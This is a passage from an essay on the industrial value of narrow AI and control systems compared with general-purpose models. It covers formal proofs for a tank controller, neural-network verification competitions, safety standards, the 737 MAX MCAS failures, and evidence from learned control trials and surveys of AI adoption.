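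Once people used these methods every day, they often stopped thinking of them as AI. Michie wrote in 1973 that programmers and operations researchers had already taken up some search techniques without knowing that AI researchers had introduced them. Needham thought AI researchers claimed too much credit, since some of their programming techniques were older than they suggested. He agreed, though, that they had packaged these techniques well and built them into programming languages.

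A company can therefore abandon its expert systems and still depend on rules in its ordering software, an optimiser in its planning office and a planner in its warehouse. Counting only products sold as AI would leave out much of the value of narrow systems.

### The records a plant would need to keep

XCON can't show what narrow systems cost to maintain today. Its catalogue changed faster than most plants do, and its programmers had the tools of the 1980s. A plant could provide much better evidence if it kept a record of every change to its control programs, models and optimisers for several years. For each change, the record would need to include:

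- the reason, such as new equipment, worn equipment, an error or a new request
- the hours that staff spent on finding the problem, making the change and testing it
- any faults that the change caused elsewhere
- how long the system was switched off or ignored
- the size and age of the program.

The hours per change matter most. Suppose a narrow system saves $300,000 a year and needs 100 changes a year, each taking four hours at $100 an hour. Maintenance costs $40,000 in the first year. If the hours per change stay the same, the system remains worthwhile for as long as the plant needs it. If they grow by 25% a year, maintenance costs about $298,000 in the tenth year, almost as much as the system saves.

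The plant would need the same records for a general-purpose system doing similar work. Staff might spend less time preparing it for each exception but more time checking its answers, and they would have to retest it whenever the supplier replaced the model. A third set of records could cover narrow programs that a language model helps to maintain. The model might write a rule change in minutes, but this would reduce the cost only if engineers could also find the older rules affected by the change faster than Digital's programmers could.

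## What can be proved about a controller

A narrow program is worth more to a plant if engineers can prove that it will never take a specific harmful action. Unlike a test, such a proof covers every situation in a stated range, but it holds only while its assumptions about the equipment are true.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank overflows at 4.00 m. A controller reads the level every 0.1 seconds. When it reads 3.80 m or more, it signals the inlet valve to close and keeps it closed until an operator resets it. The valve takes 5 seconds to close, and the level never rises faster than 0.02 m per second.

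In the worst case, the level reaches 3.80 m just after a reading. The controller reacts up to 0.1 seconds later, and the valve then needs 5 seconds, so the level can keep rising for at most 5.1 seconds:

3.80 + 0.02 × 5.1 = 3.902 m

The tank therefore can't overflow, and there are 9.8 cm to spare. The calculation is cautious because it assumes full flow until the valve has shut. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, the level would stop at 3.852 m, but to rely on that figure, the engineers would have to know how the valve behaves when partly closed.

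Suppose the sensor reads 0.10 m low. The controller then reacts when the true level is 3.90 m, and the level can reach 4.002 m, which is 2 mm too high. The program has not changed and the arithmetic is still correct, but the proof no longer applies to the tank because it assumed an accurate sensor.

The general formula is

highest level = s + e + r × (t + c)

where s is the level at which the controller acts, e is how far the sensor reads low, r is the fastest rise, t is the time between readings and c is the valve's closing time. The engineers can use it to see which assumptions matter most:

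| What goes wrong | Highest possible level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.902 m |
| Sensor reads 0.05 m low | 3.952 m |
| Level rises at 0.03 m per second | 3.953 m |
| Both of these together | 4.003 m |
| Sensor reads 0.10 m low | 4.002 m |
| Valve takes 12 seconds to close | 4.042 m |

A sensor error of 5 cm is harmless on its own, and so is the faster flow, but together they could make the tank overflow. Engineers who expect errors of up to 10 cm can have the controller act at 3.70 m instead, which brings the limit back to 3.902 m but reduces storage by 10 cm. If the valve jams open, no setting will prevent an overflow, so the tank needs a second valve.

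### Invariants and model checking

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a system can reach. The usual way to prove one is to show that it is true at the start and that no single step can make it false.

"The level is at most 4.00 m" is an invariant of the tank, but this method can't prove it directly. If the level were 3.999 m with the valve open, the statement would be true, but it could be false a tenth of a second later. The tank never gets into that state, but nothing in the statement rules it out. The engineers need a stronger invariant with two cases:

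- If the controller has not yet told the valve to close, the level at the last reading was below 3.80 m.
- If the valve is closing and needs k more seconds, the level plus 0.02 × k is at most 3.902 m.

Suppose the tank starts below 3.80 m with the valve open. The level can rise by at most 0.002 m before the next reading, so it stays below 3.802 m. If the controller then signals the valve to close, k is 5 and the sum in the second case is below 3.902 m. During each later tenth of a second, the level rises by at most 0.002 m while 0.02 × k falls by exactly 0.002 m, so the sum can't increase. When k reaches zero, the inflow has stopped and the level is at most 3.902 m. This proves the limit for any inflow that never exceeds the stated rate.

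Finding a strong enough invariant takes skill. A model checker, the kind of program that researchers have used to check generated controller code, avoids much of this work by searching all the reachable states. If engineers record the level to the nearest millimetre and the valve's position in 51 steps, the tank has at most

4,001 levels × 51 valve positions × 2 commands = 408,102 states

A computer can search these states quickly. But ten such tanks have about 10⁵⁶ combined states, far too many to visit one by one. This growth is called state explosion, and Lighthill blamed the same kind of growth for the failure of general programs.

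Engineers have several ways to avoid checking every state individually. They can leave out variables that don't affect the property being checked, or use a symbolic model checker, which represents huge sets of states with a single formula. In a plant with several tanks, they can also check each tank separately if they assume the greatest inflow that the others could cause. These methods are easier to use when the controller has one job and few connections to the rest of the plant.

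Paris's driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998, shows that proof with invariants can work on a large industrial program. Its developers used the B method, in which programmers state invariants and prove that every operation preserves them. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006), by the method's inventor, Jean-Raymond Abrial, reports that they wrote 115,000 lines of B and turned them into 86,000 lines of program code. Software automatically proved most of the 27,800 statements that required proof. People guided the proofs of the other 8.1%, or about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months. The program was far larger than a tank controller, but its developers could still state exactly what it must never do. The proofs covered the software, not the brakes or the track equipment.

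### How engineers check a neural network

To verify a trained network, engineers choose an input region, such as every level between 3 m and 4 m, and an output property, such as a valve opening of no more than 80%. A verifier then tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property, or to find an input that doesn't.

The networks in these tests often use a type of neuron called a ReLU, which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Suppose a tiny network takes a reading x between 0 and 2 and calculates

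a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
output = a − b

The engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest form of bound propagation works out the range of each neuron in turn. Here a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because a can be 2 only when x is 2, and b is then 1, not 0.

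The verifier can now split the region at x = 1. Below 1, b is always zero, so the output is x, which is at most 1. Above 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The output can't exceed 1.5 in either half, which proves the property for the whole region. Splitting a problem and bounding each part is called branch and bound. It can be very slow because each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The verifier needs bounds tight enough to rule out nearly all of them without trying them.

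The standard early test case was ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of these networks, including whether the system ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days and others did not finish.

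These checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 of them, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. Three verifiers settled every check, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in the other 47. A violation means that the network gives wrong advice, as the property defines it, for at least one input. It doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide, because the checks don't include the aircraft's movement.

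The competition has grown since the previous year, when eight teams took part, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 verifiers, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. Some of its results were:

| What the network does | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
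|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Predicts good settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies sentences, after another model turns them into numbers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises objects from a robot's camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
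| Recognises traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The size of a network poorly predicts what engineers can prove about it. The winner proved every property of the largest network and none of the traffic-sign networks. The range of inputs a proof covers matters just as much. In the camera test, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so even a complete proof gives little assurance about a robot that drives across a room. The ACAS Xu properties cover much wider ranges of speed, distance and angle, partly because the networks have only five inputs.

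The sentence test also shows why these methods can't yet verify general-purpose systems. Its designers wanted to verify that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human, and when a medical question could lead to harmful advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies those numbers, not the language model itself. Most of the checks found a violation, although the numbers that caused it may not correspond to any real sentence.

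### Mistakes by the verifiers

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues gave verifiers 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 were penalized for wrong answers. One unfinished program was penalized on 955 checks, partly because of a late bug, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, on 94. α,β-CROWN was penalized on one, in a test whose designers had deliberately included hard-to-find violations.

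Rounding causes subtler problems. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its calculations. An input very close to the edge of a property may therefore pass on one machine and fail on another. The organisers dealt with this by specifying which software judges each violation, but a plant would do better to leave a margin, for example by proving a limit of 79% when it needs 80%.

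The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main track and settled 3,108 checks. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent, mostly using Anthropic's general-purpose model Opus 4.8. This is good evidence for using general systems to build narrow tools. But the competition was only a test, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck never makes a mistake. The organisers' long-term aim is for every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

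### Adding the plant to the proof

To prove that a neural-network controller keeps a tank from overflowing, engineers have to model the plant as well as the network, as they did with the rising water. The verifier starts with a set of possible states. At each step, it computes a range that contains every command the network could give, then a range that contains every state the plant could reach before the next command. Each range is slightly too wide, and the errors can build up until the result is too imprecise to prove that the tank won't overflow.

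*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) tests four verifiers on 12 problems of this kind. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, which is tiny compared with the largest network in the other competition. All four verifiers proved, each in 4 seconds or less, that a car with a neural-network cruise controller keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows down.

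Other problems were much harder. One verifier took 33 seconds to prove that a small drone would reach a certain height and stay there, and another took nearly an hour. A third could prove this only for a range of starting positions and speeds a hundredth as wide. None could prove that a spacecraft would stay below its speed limit as it approached another spacecraft, although simulations suggested that it would. Apart from some gains in speed, the results were essentially the same as in 2025.

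One problem involved VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for 10 seconds. The pilot follows each piece of advice but can choose how hard to accelerate. Some verifiers can't efficiently check every choice, so the organisers let them assume either that the pilot always picks the middle option or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

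| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot picks the middle option | Pilot picks the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe or unsafe depending on what the engineers assume about the pilot. Assumptions about timing can also change the result. Three verifiers proved that a controller would bring a pendulum to the right angle in time, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation. It modelled the controller as adjusting its output continuously, while the others modelled it as doing so every 0.05 seconds. Each result is correct under its own assumption, so which one applies depends on the timing of the actual machine.

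Engineers can make proofs easier by training a network to be verifiable. Sasaki and colleagues report on two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. One verifier took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and about 2 seconds on one trained on whole ranges of positions instead of single points. Plant operators who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

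These proofs assume that the valve closes when the controller signals it to. Real valves sometimes stick, so safety engineers also need to know how likely the equipment is to fail. The main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

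| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tank has a separate safety function with its own sensor and valve, and that hidden faults develop in it at a rate of 0.01 a year. If staff test it once a year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the function is broken at any moment is about

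0.01 × ½ = 0.005

A safety system that fails 1 time in 200 when it is needed is in the SIL 2 range. If the ordinary controller fails to stop the filling once every 10 years, the tank should overflow about once in 2,000 years. But this assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they share a sensor, one false reading can disable both, and the tank may overflow the first time that happens.

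Besides setting target failure rates, IEC 61508 sets out how engineers should specify, write and check safety software, with stricter methods at higher levels. It does so because a program doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Its 2010 edition recommends formal methods, which include the proofs described above, at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

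A maker can't easily avoid this by letting a learned component build up a good record. SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and to be 95% confident that a function meets that limit, the maker would need about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is more than 3,400 years for one machine, or about three and a half years for 1,000 machines, and the count would have to start again whenever someone retrained the network.

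### The rules for learned safety components

Standards bodies are still working out how to fit learned components into this system. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements for products.

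ISO/IEC is developing a specification with requirements, TS 22440, in three parts. It registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is finished, a company that wants a neural network inside a safety function has to agree with its assessor on much of the evidence case by case. Keeping the network outside a conventional safety function is easier, because the assessor can apply IEC 61508 to that function and largely leave the network out of the argument.

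The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The requirement clearly covers a component that continues to learn in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a network with frozen weights.

Such components were also due to come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moves machinery to a different part of the Act. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. The online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which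 these should apply. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These are mostly rules about how a company works. They should make it more likely that someone notices a bad sensor or an overlooked hazard, but a company could follow all of them without proving anything about what its network will do.

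### What happened with MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a narrow automatic function can be dangerous even when it works as its designers intended. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Its only function was to tilt the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down if it was too high during manual flight with the flaps up. MCAS was deterministic, did not learn, and had rules short enough for an engineer to read.

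MCAS estimated the position of the nose from the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that this sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea in October 2018 with 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with 157 people on board. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported that one sensor's reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees while the other's never exceeded 15.3. US investigators disagreed with the bureau about why the sensor failed, but both concluded that MCAS had acted on the false reading.

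The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance, the crew's handling of the emergency, and Boeing's incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. Based on those assumptions, Boeing had judged a single sensor acceptable, and the design had met all the certification requirements. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, and landed safely. Pilots could therefore save the aircraft, but Boeing had been wrong to count on them to do so.

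The US National Transportation Safety Board explained part of the mistake in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause this. In the real failures, that reading also made the pilot's control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had a much harder problem than the test pilots.

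Engineers could easily have repeated these mistakes in a proof about MCAS. They could have proved that it moved the stabiliser only when its sensor reported a high angle, and by no more than 2.5 degrees at a time. Both properties are true, but proving them would not have prevented the crashes. MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it, so the limit on each movement did not limit the total.

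A model checker could instead have tested the claim that one false reading could never move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total. It would have found a counterexample within a few steps: the sensor sticks at a high angle, MCAS acts, the pilot partly corrects it, and MCAS acts again. The function was simple enough to check, but the engineers had left this fault out of the conditions they assumed.

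This is strong evidence against treating a narrow system as safe because it is narrow. It is weaker evidence for using a general-purpose system instead, which would also have depended on its sensors and on what its makers assumed about pilots. Boeing fixed MCAS with another narrow function. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again in 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. The new version also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and always weakly enough that the pilot can overcome it with the control column. Two sensors can still be wrong in the same way, for example if the same workshop calibrates both badly.

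With a narrow controller, engineers can state and check a small property and list the few assumptions it depends on. The tank's proof depends on the sensor's error, the water's fastest rate of rise, the time between readings, the valve's closing time and the valve staying closed. Staff can compare the sensor with a second one, time the valve every few months and fit a narrower inlet pipe so that the water can't rise faster than the proof assumes. The proof doesn't depend on why the tank is filling. An operator, a scheduling program or a general-purpose agent could request more water, and the limit of 3.902 m would still apply, provided that none of them can change the controller, its settings or the valve.

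## Where measured industrial value has come from

Whether narrow systems deliver most of AI's industrial value depends partly on whether "most" refers to all the value automation already produces or only to the value companies have yet to gain.

In a hypothetical plant, existing controllers, optimisers and planning software produce 40 units of value a year. Better control would add 3 units, predicting equipment failures 2, and help with engineering and office work 4. In this example, narrow systems would provide the first two gains and general-purpose systems the third.

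| Value counted | From narrow systems | Total | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further gains | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Further gains, if those in engineering and office work double | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Existing value and further gains | 45 | 49 | 92% |
| Existing value and further gains, with the same doubling | 45 | 53 | 85% |

Two people can agree on every fact about this plant and still put the narrow share at 56% or 92%, depending on whether they count only further gains or include the existing 40 units. Whether the gains from general-purpose systems will double is a disagreement of substance, about how much general models will be able to do. A company deciding what to buy next should look at further gains, because it already has the 40 units. It should also look at the amount as well as the share. Without general-purpose systems, the plant would give up 4 units a year, or 8 if the gains double,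 whichever total is used to calculate the share.

Narrow systems do some of the engineering work, including design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes AlphaChip, a narrow Google DeepMind program that lays out a computer chip by placing one component at a time. According to its developers, Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips. A general model can also write a narrow control program, in which case both contribute to the value.

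### What better control has saved

Refineries have used model predictive control for decades, but companies usually calculate its return instead of measuring it. They compare how much a product's quality varied before and after installation, work out how much closer to the limit the plant can now run, and put a price on the difference. In Skogestad's example, better control let the plant lower its purity target by one percentage point. If that point costs $400,000 a year in energy, the controller is worth that much. This calculation assumes that nothing else reduced the variation, but engineers often repair sticking valves and faulty sensors when they install a controller, and the repairs alone might have achieved part of the improvement.

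Comparisons between methods can be just as loose. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that a learned controller cut energy costs by 8% against a baseline, and calls this comparable to the savings from model predictive control. But the model predictive control figures come from other publications, so the comparison doesn't show which method would save more on the same plant.

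The best-known results for learned control come from Google's data centres. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced that its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Staff carried out that system's recommendations. In 2018 DeepMind announced a version that controlled the cooling directly and saved about 30% on average. Both figures come from DeepMind and cover only the energy used for cooling. In a data centre that uses 10% of its electricity for cooling, a 30% saving would cut total electricity use by 3%.

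DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, later ran a much better documented test in commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In another long trial, at a Japanese chemical plant, a program from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, took over control of two valves on a distillation column.

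| Where | Compared with | Duration | Reported saving | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cooling plant | A tuned rule-based controller | About 3 months | 9% of the cooling plant's energy | The developers |
| Mixed-use building | A tuned rule-based controller | About 3 months | 13% of the cooling plant's energy | The developers |
| Distillation column | Operators setting the valves by hand | Almost a year | 40% of the steam used to keep the liquid level steady | The supplier and its customer |

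In the buildings, the learned system read about 50 measurements every five minutes. It generated 100,000 possible combinations of settings, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The system was narrow but not deterministic, because it occasionally tried a less certain choice to learn from the result.

To make the comparison fair, the developers ran the plant with the learned system and the rule-based controller on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather. The analysts discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Engineers had improved the rule-based controller beforehand, so Luo and colleagues expect the learned system to save more in a typical building.

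There is also a reason to expect less. The system did best in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment had capacity to spare, and the trials took place between the hot and cool seasons. If a building used 70% of its cooling energy in hot months, and the system saved 5% then and 13% during the rest of the year, the annual saving would be

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 13% = 7.4%

The savings also grew during one of the trials, but the developers could not tell whether this was caused by the system's learning, the weather or their own software fixes.

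The learning system still needed a specification. The team and the building managers wrote 59 limits on what the system could do and 24 on the readings it should maintain. The managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but found it hard to list every limit in advance, and some combinations of limits left the system with no permitted action. Writing these limits costs money at every new building. A 9% saving at a site that spends $500,000 a year on cooling is $45,000 a year, which would not pay for many weeks of specialist engineering.

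Rawat treats the buildings as two live experiments, not as evidence of lasting, widespread use. He won't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive. Luo and colleagues, however, say that their main algorithm resembles the one used in the data centres. Whether the data-centre system used reinforcement learning matters little to a company choosing between narrow and general systems, because it was a narrow, learned system either way.

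Independent evidence does not yet match these early results. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments, and that simplified assumptions about demand inflate savings in simulation. It also finds that some controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of learned controllers running real industrial energy systems.

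### Four years on a distillation column

The chemical plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves on the column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID control and more advanced conventional methods had not solved the problem.

According to Control Global's 2026 follow-up, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers first trained the program on a simulator built from plant data. For six months it only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves by itself for 35 days in early 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2022) said this had eliminated all losses from such product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had adopted the program permanently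 after almost a year of tests.

The 40% saving refers only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote to the announcement. If that were 5% of a plant's steam, the plant would save 2% overall. The saving was also measured against manual control, while the buildings' learned system was compared with an automatic controller that already worked. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had failed there, so the result is weak evidence of what the program would save on an ordinary column. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that worked well.

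The program's durability is more impressive. Sakura said it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problem caused by the model. But accounts differ on how much maintenance it needed. The 2023 announcement said the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different changes, but a buyer would want to know how often the supplier had to revise the model. Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support, so it is not an independent check.

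These trials support narrow systems, but not hand-written rules, which the learned system outperformed in the buildings. Rules were still important at ENEOS, where fixed limits restricted what the program could do, existing alarms and safety functions stayed active, and operators could switch back to ordinary control. Rawat finds a similar pattern in other industries, where companies generally confine reinforcement learning to one component of a larger system.

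### Maintenance and robots

Researchers often publish how accurately a program predicts failures, but accuracy is not a financial return. Consider a factory with 100 pumps, of which 10 fail each year. A program warns staff about seven of these failures in time, and each warning saves $50,000. It also raises 40 false alarms, and each one costs $3,000 to investigate. The annual gain is

7 × $50,000 − 40 × $3,000 = $230,000

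With 120 false alarms, the factory would lose $10,000 a year, although the program would still catch the same seven failures.

Even the $350,000 for avoided failures is hard to verify. Once staff replace a bearing, nobody can know whether it would have failed. A supplier that counts every replacement as an avoided breakdown will exaggerate the saving. A company could measure the saving by installing the program on a random half of its less critical pumps and comparing breakdowns and repair costs between the two halves.

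The usual figures for savings from predictive maintenance rest on weaker evidence than this. The US Department of Energy's guide *Operations & Maintenance Best Practices* (2010) cites past studies that estimated savings of 8% to 12% compared with servicing equipment on a fixed schedule. Those studies predate most current machine-learning products. Predictive maintenance may well be worth 2 units to the invented plant, but there is much less public evidence for that than for the gains from better control.

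The evidence on industrial robots is stronger, because economists with no commercial interest in them have studied them across many companies. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that the growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the 14 years. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years.

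Companies choose whether to buy robots, so some adopters might have grown anyway. Still, these are the best results for ordinary programmed automation. Most robots of that period repeated movements an engineer had programmed, usually behind a fence, and needed no learning.

### AI in American factories before ChatGPT

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on much broader evidence, a compulsory US Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. Only 22.8% reported using any AI as of 2021, and the share was far lower after adjusting for how heavily each plant used it. Plants most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise.

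ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so nearly all of this AI must have been narrow. The survey's second most common type of answer was that there was nothing suitable to use AI for, which is a problem for the view that narrow tools already cover most of what industry needs. Some of these plants may have lacked tasks large enough to justify a dedicated tool, and others may have had ordinary automation that already did the job.

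In a preliminary paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the same team studied how plants that adopted AI performed, combining surveys for 2017 and 2021 with almost a decade of performance data. They scored each plant on how much AI it used and compared the scores with total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used to produce it. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with 1.33% lower productivity.

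This is a correlation, and struggling plants might simply be more likely to try AI. To get closer to cause and effect, the study used differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back, and estimated a loss of about 44%. It warns that this figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, and that well-prepared companies would do much better. Such a large estimate is also a reason to be cautious about the method, but the direction was the same on average across the methods the study tried.

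The losses seem to have come from disruption. Plants that used AI built up more unfinished stock, bought more robots and cut staff. At older plants, about half the lost productivity came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

Results improved later. Among younger plants, a rise of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among companies of all ages, heavier use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These comparisons cover only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that closed because of the early losses.

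Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of a graph that dips before it rises. If a plant loses $200,000 a year for two years and then gains $100,000 a year, it doesn't recover its losses until the end of the sixth year. A 35-day or three-month trial would miss most of this, because it measures how well the controller runs, not how installing it affects the company. The census results therefore weaken the case that narrow AI pays off quickly. They don't show that general models would avoid the dip, since a company would have to reorganise work around those too.

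### What companies report about general models

There are no trials of general models in industrial plants comparable to the building trials. McElheran and colleagues note that researchers have measured gains from AI in software development and customer support, but that evidence beyond such individual tasks is scarce. KUKA's reported time savings on control programs are more relevant, but they do not measure profit.

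The best-known current figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries that the consulting company McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

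The two figures do not establish whether agents produce profit, because they describe different groups. The 40% refers only to large organisations, while the 37% includes smaller ones, where the share scaling agents stayed at 22%. The 37% also covers every kind of AI, so some of the profit may have come from specialised tools.

The gains from AI could also grow while the share of companies reporting them stays flat. If 37 of 100 companies each earned an extra 1% from AI one year and 3% the next, the share would stay at 37% while the gains tripled. The survey gives some evidence against this. Only about 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant, and that share did not grow either.

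Individual workers were much more positive, and 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. This can be true without any effect on profit. An engineer who writes a report in two hours instead of four saves the company money only if the other two hours go into something useful. Respondents may also be wrong about how much time they save.

Agents remain rare in manufacturing, where narrow systems are strongest. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* shows that 12% of the survey's respondents reported scaling agents in IT but only 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of any department. Yet manufacturing was one of the three departments where respondents most often said that AI of some kind had reduced costs. A natural explanation is that much of that saving came from other kinds of AI, though the survey doesn't separate them.

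The survey also offers some support for using general models to build narrow tools. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The survey didn't record whether these tools were narrow or cost less to maintain. About one respondent in five said the running costs of AI had limited its use.

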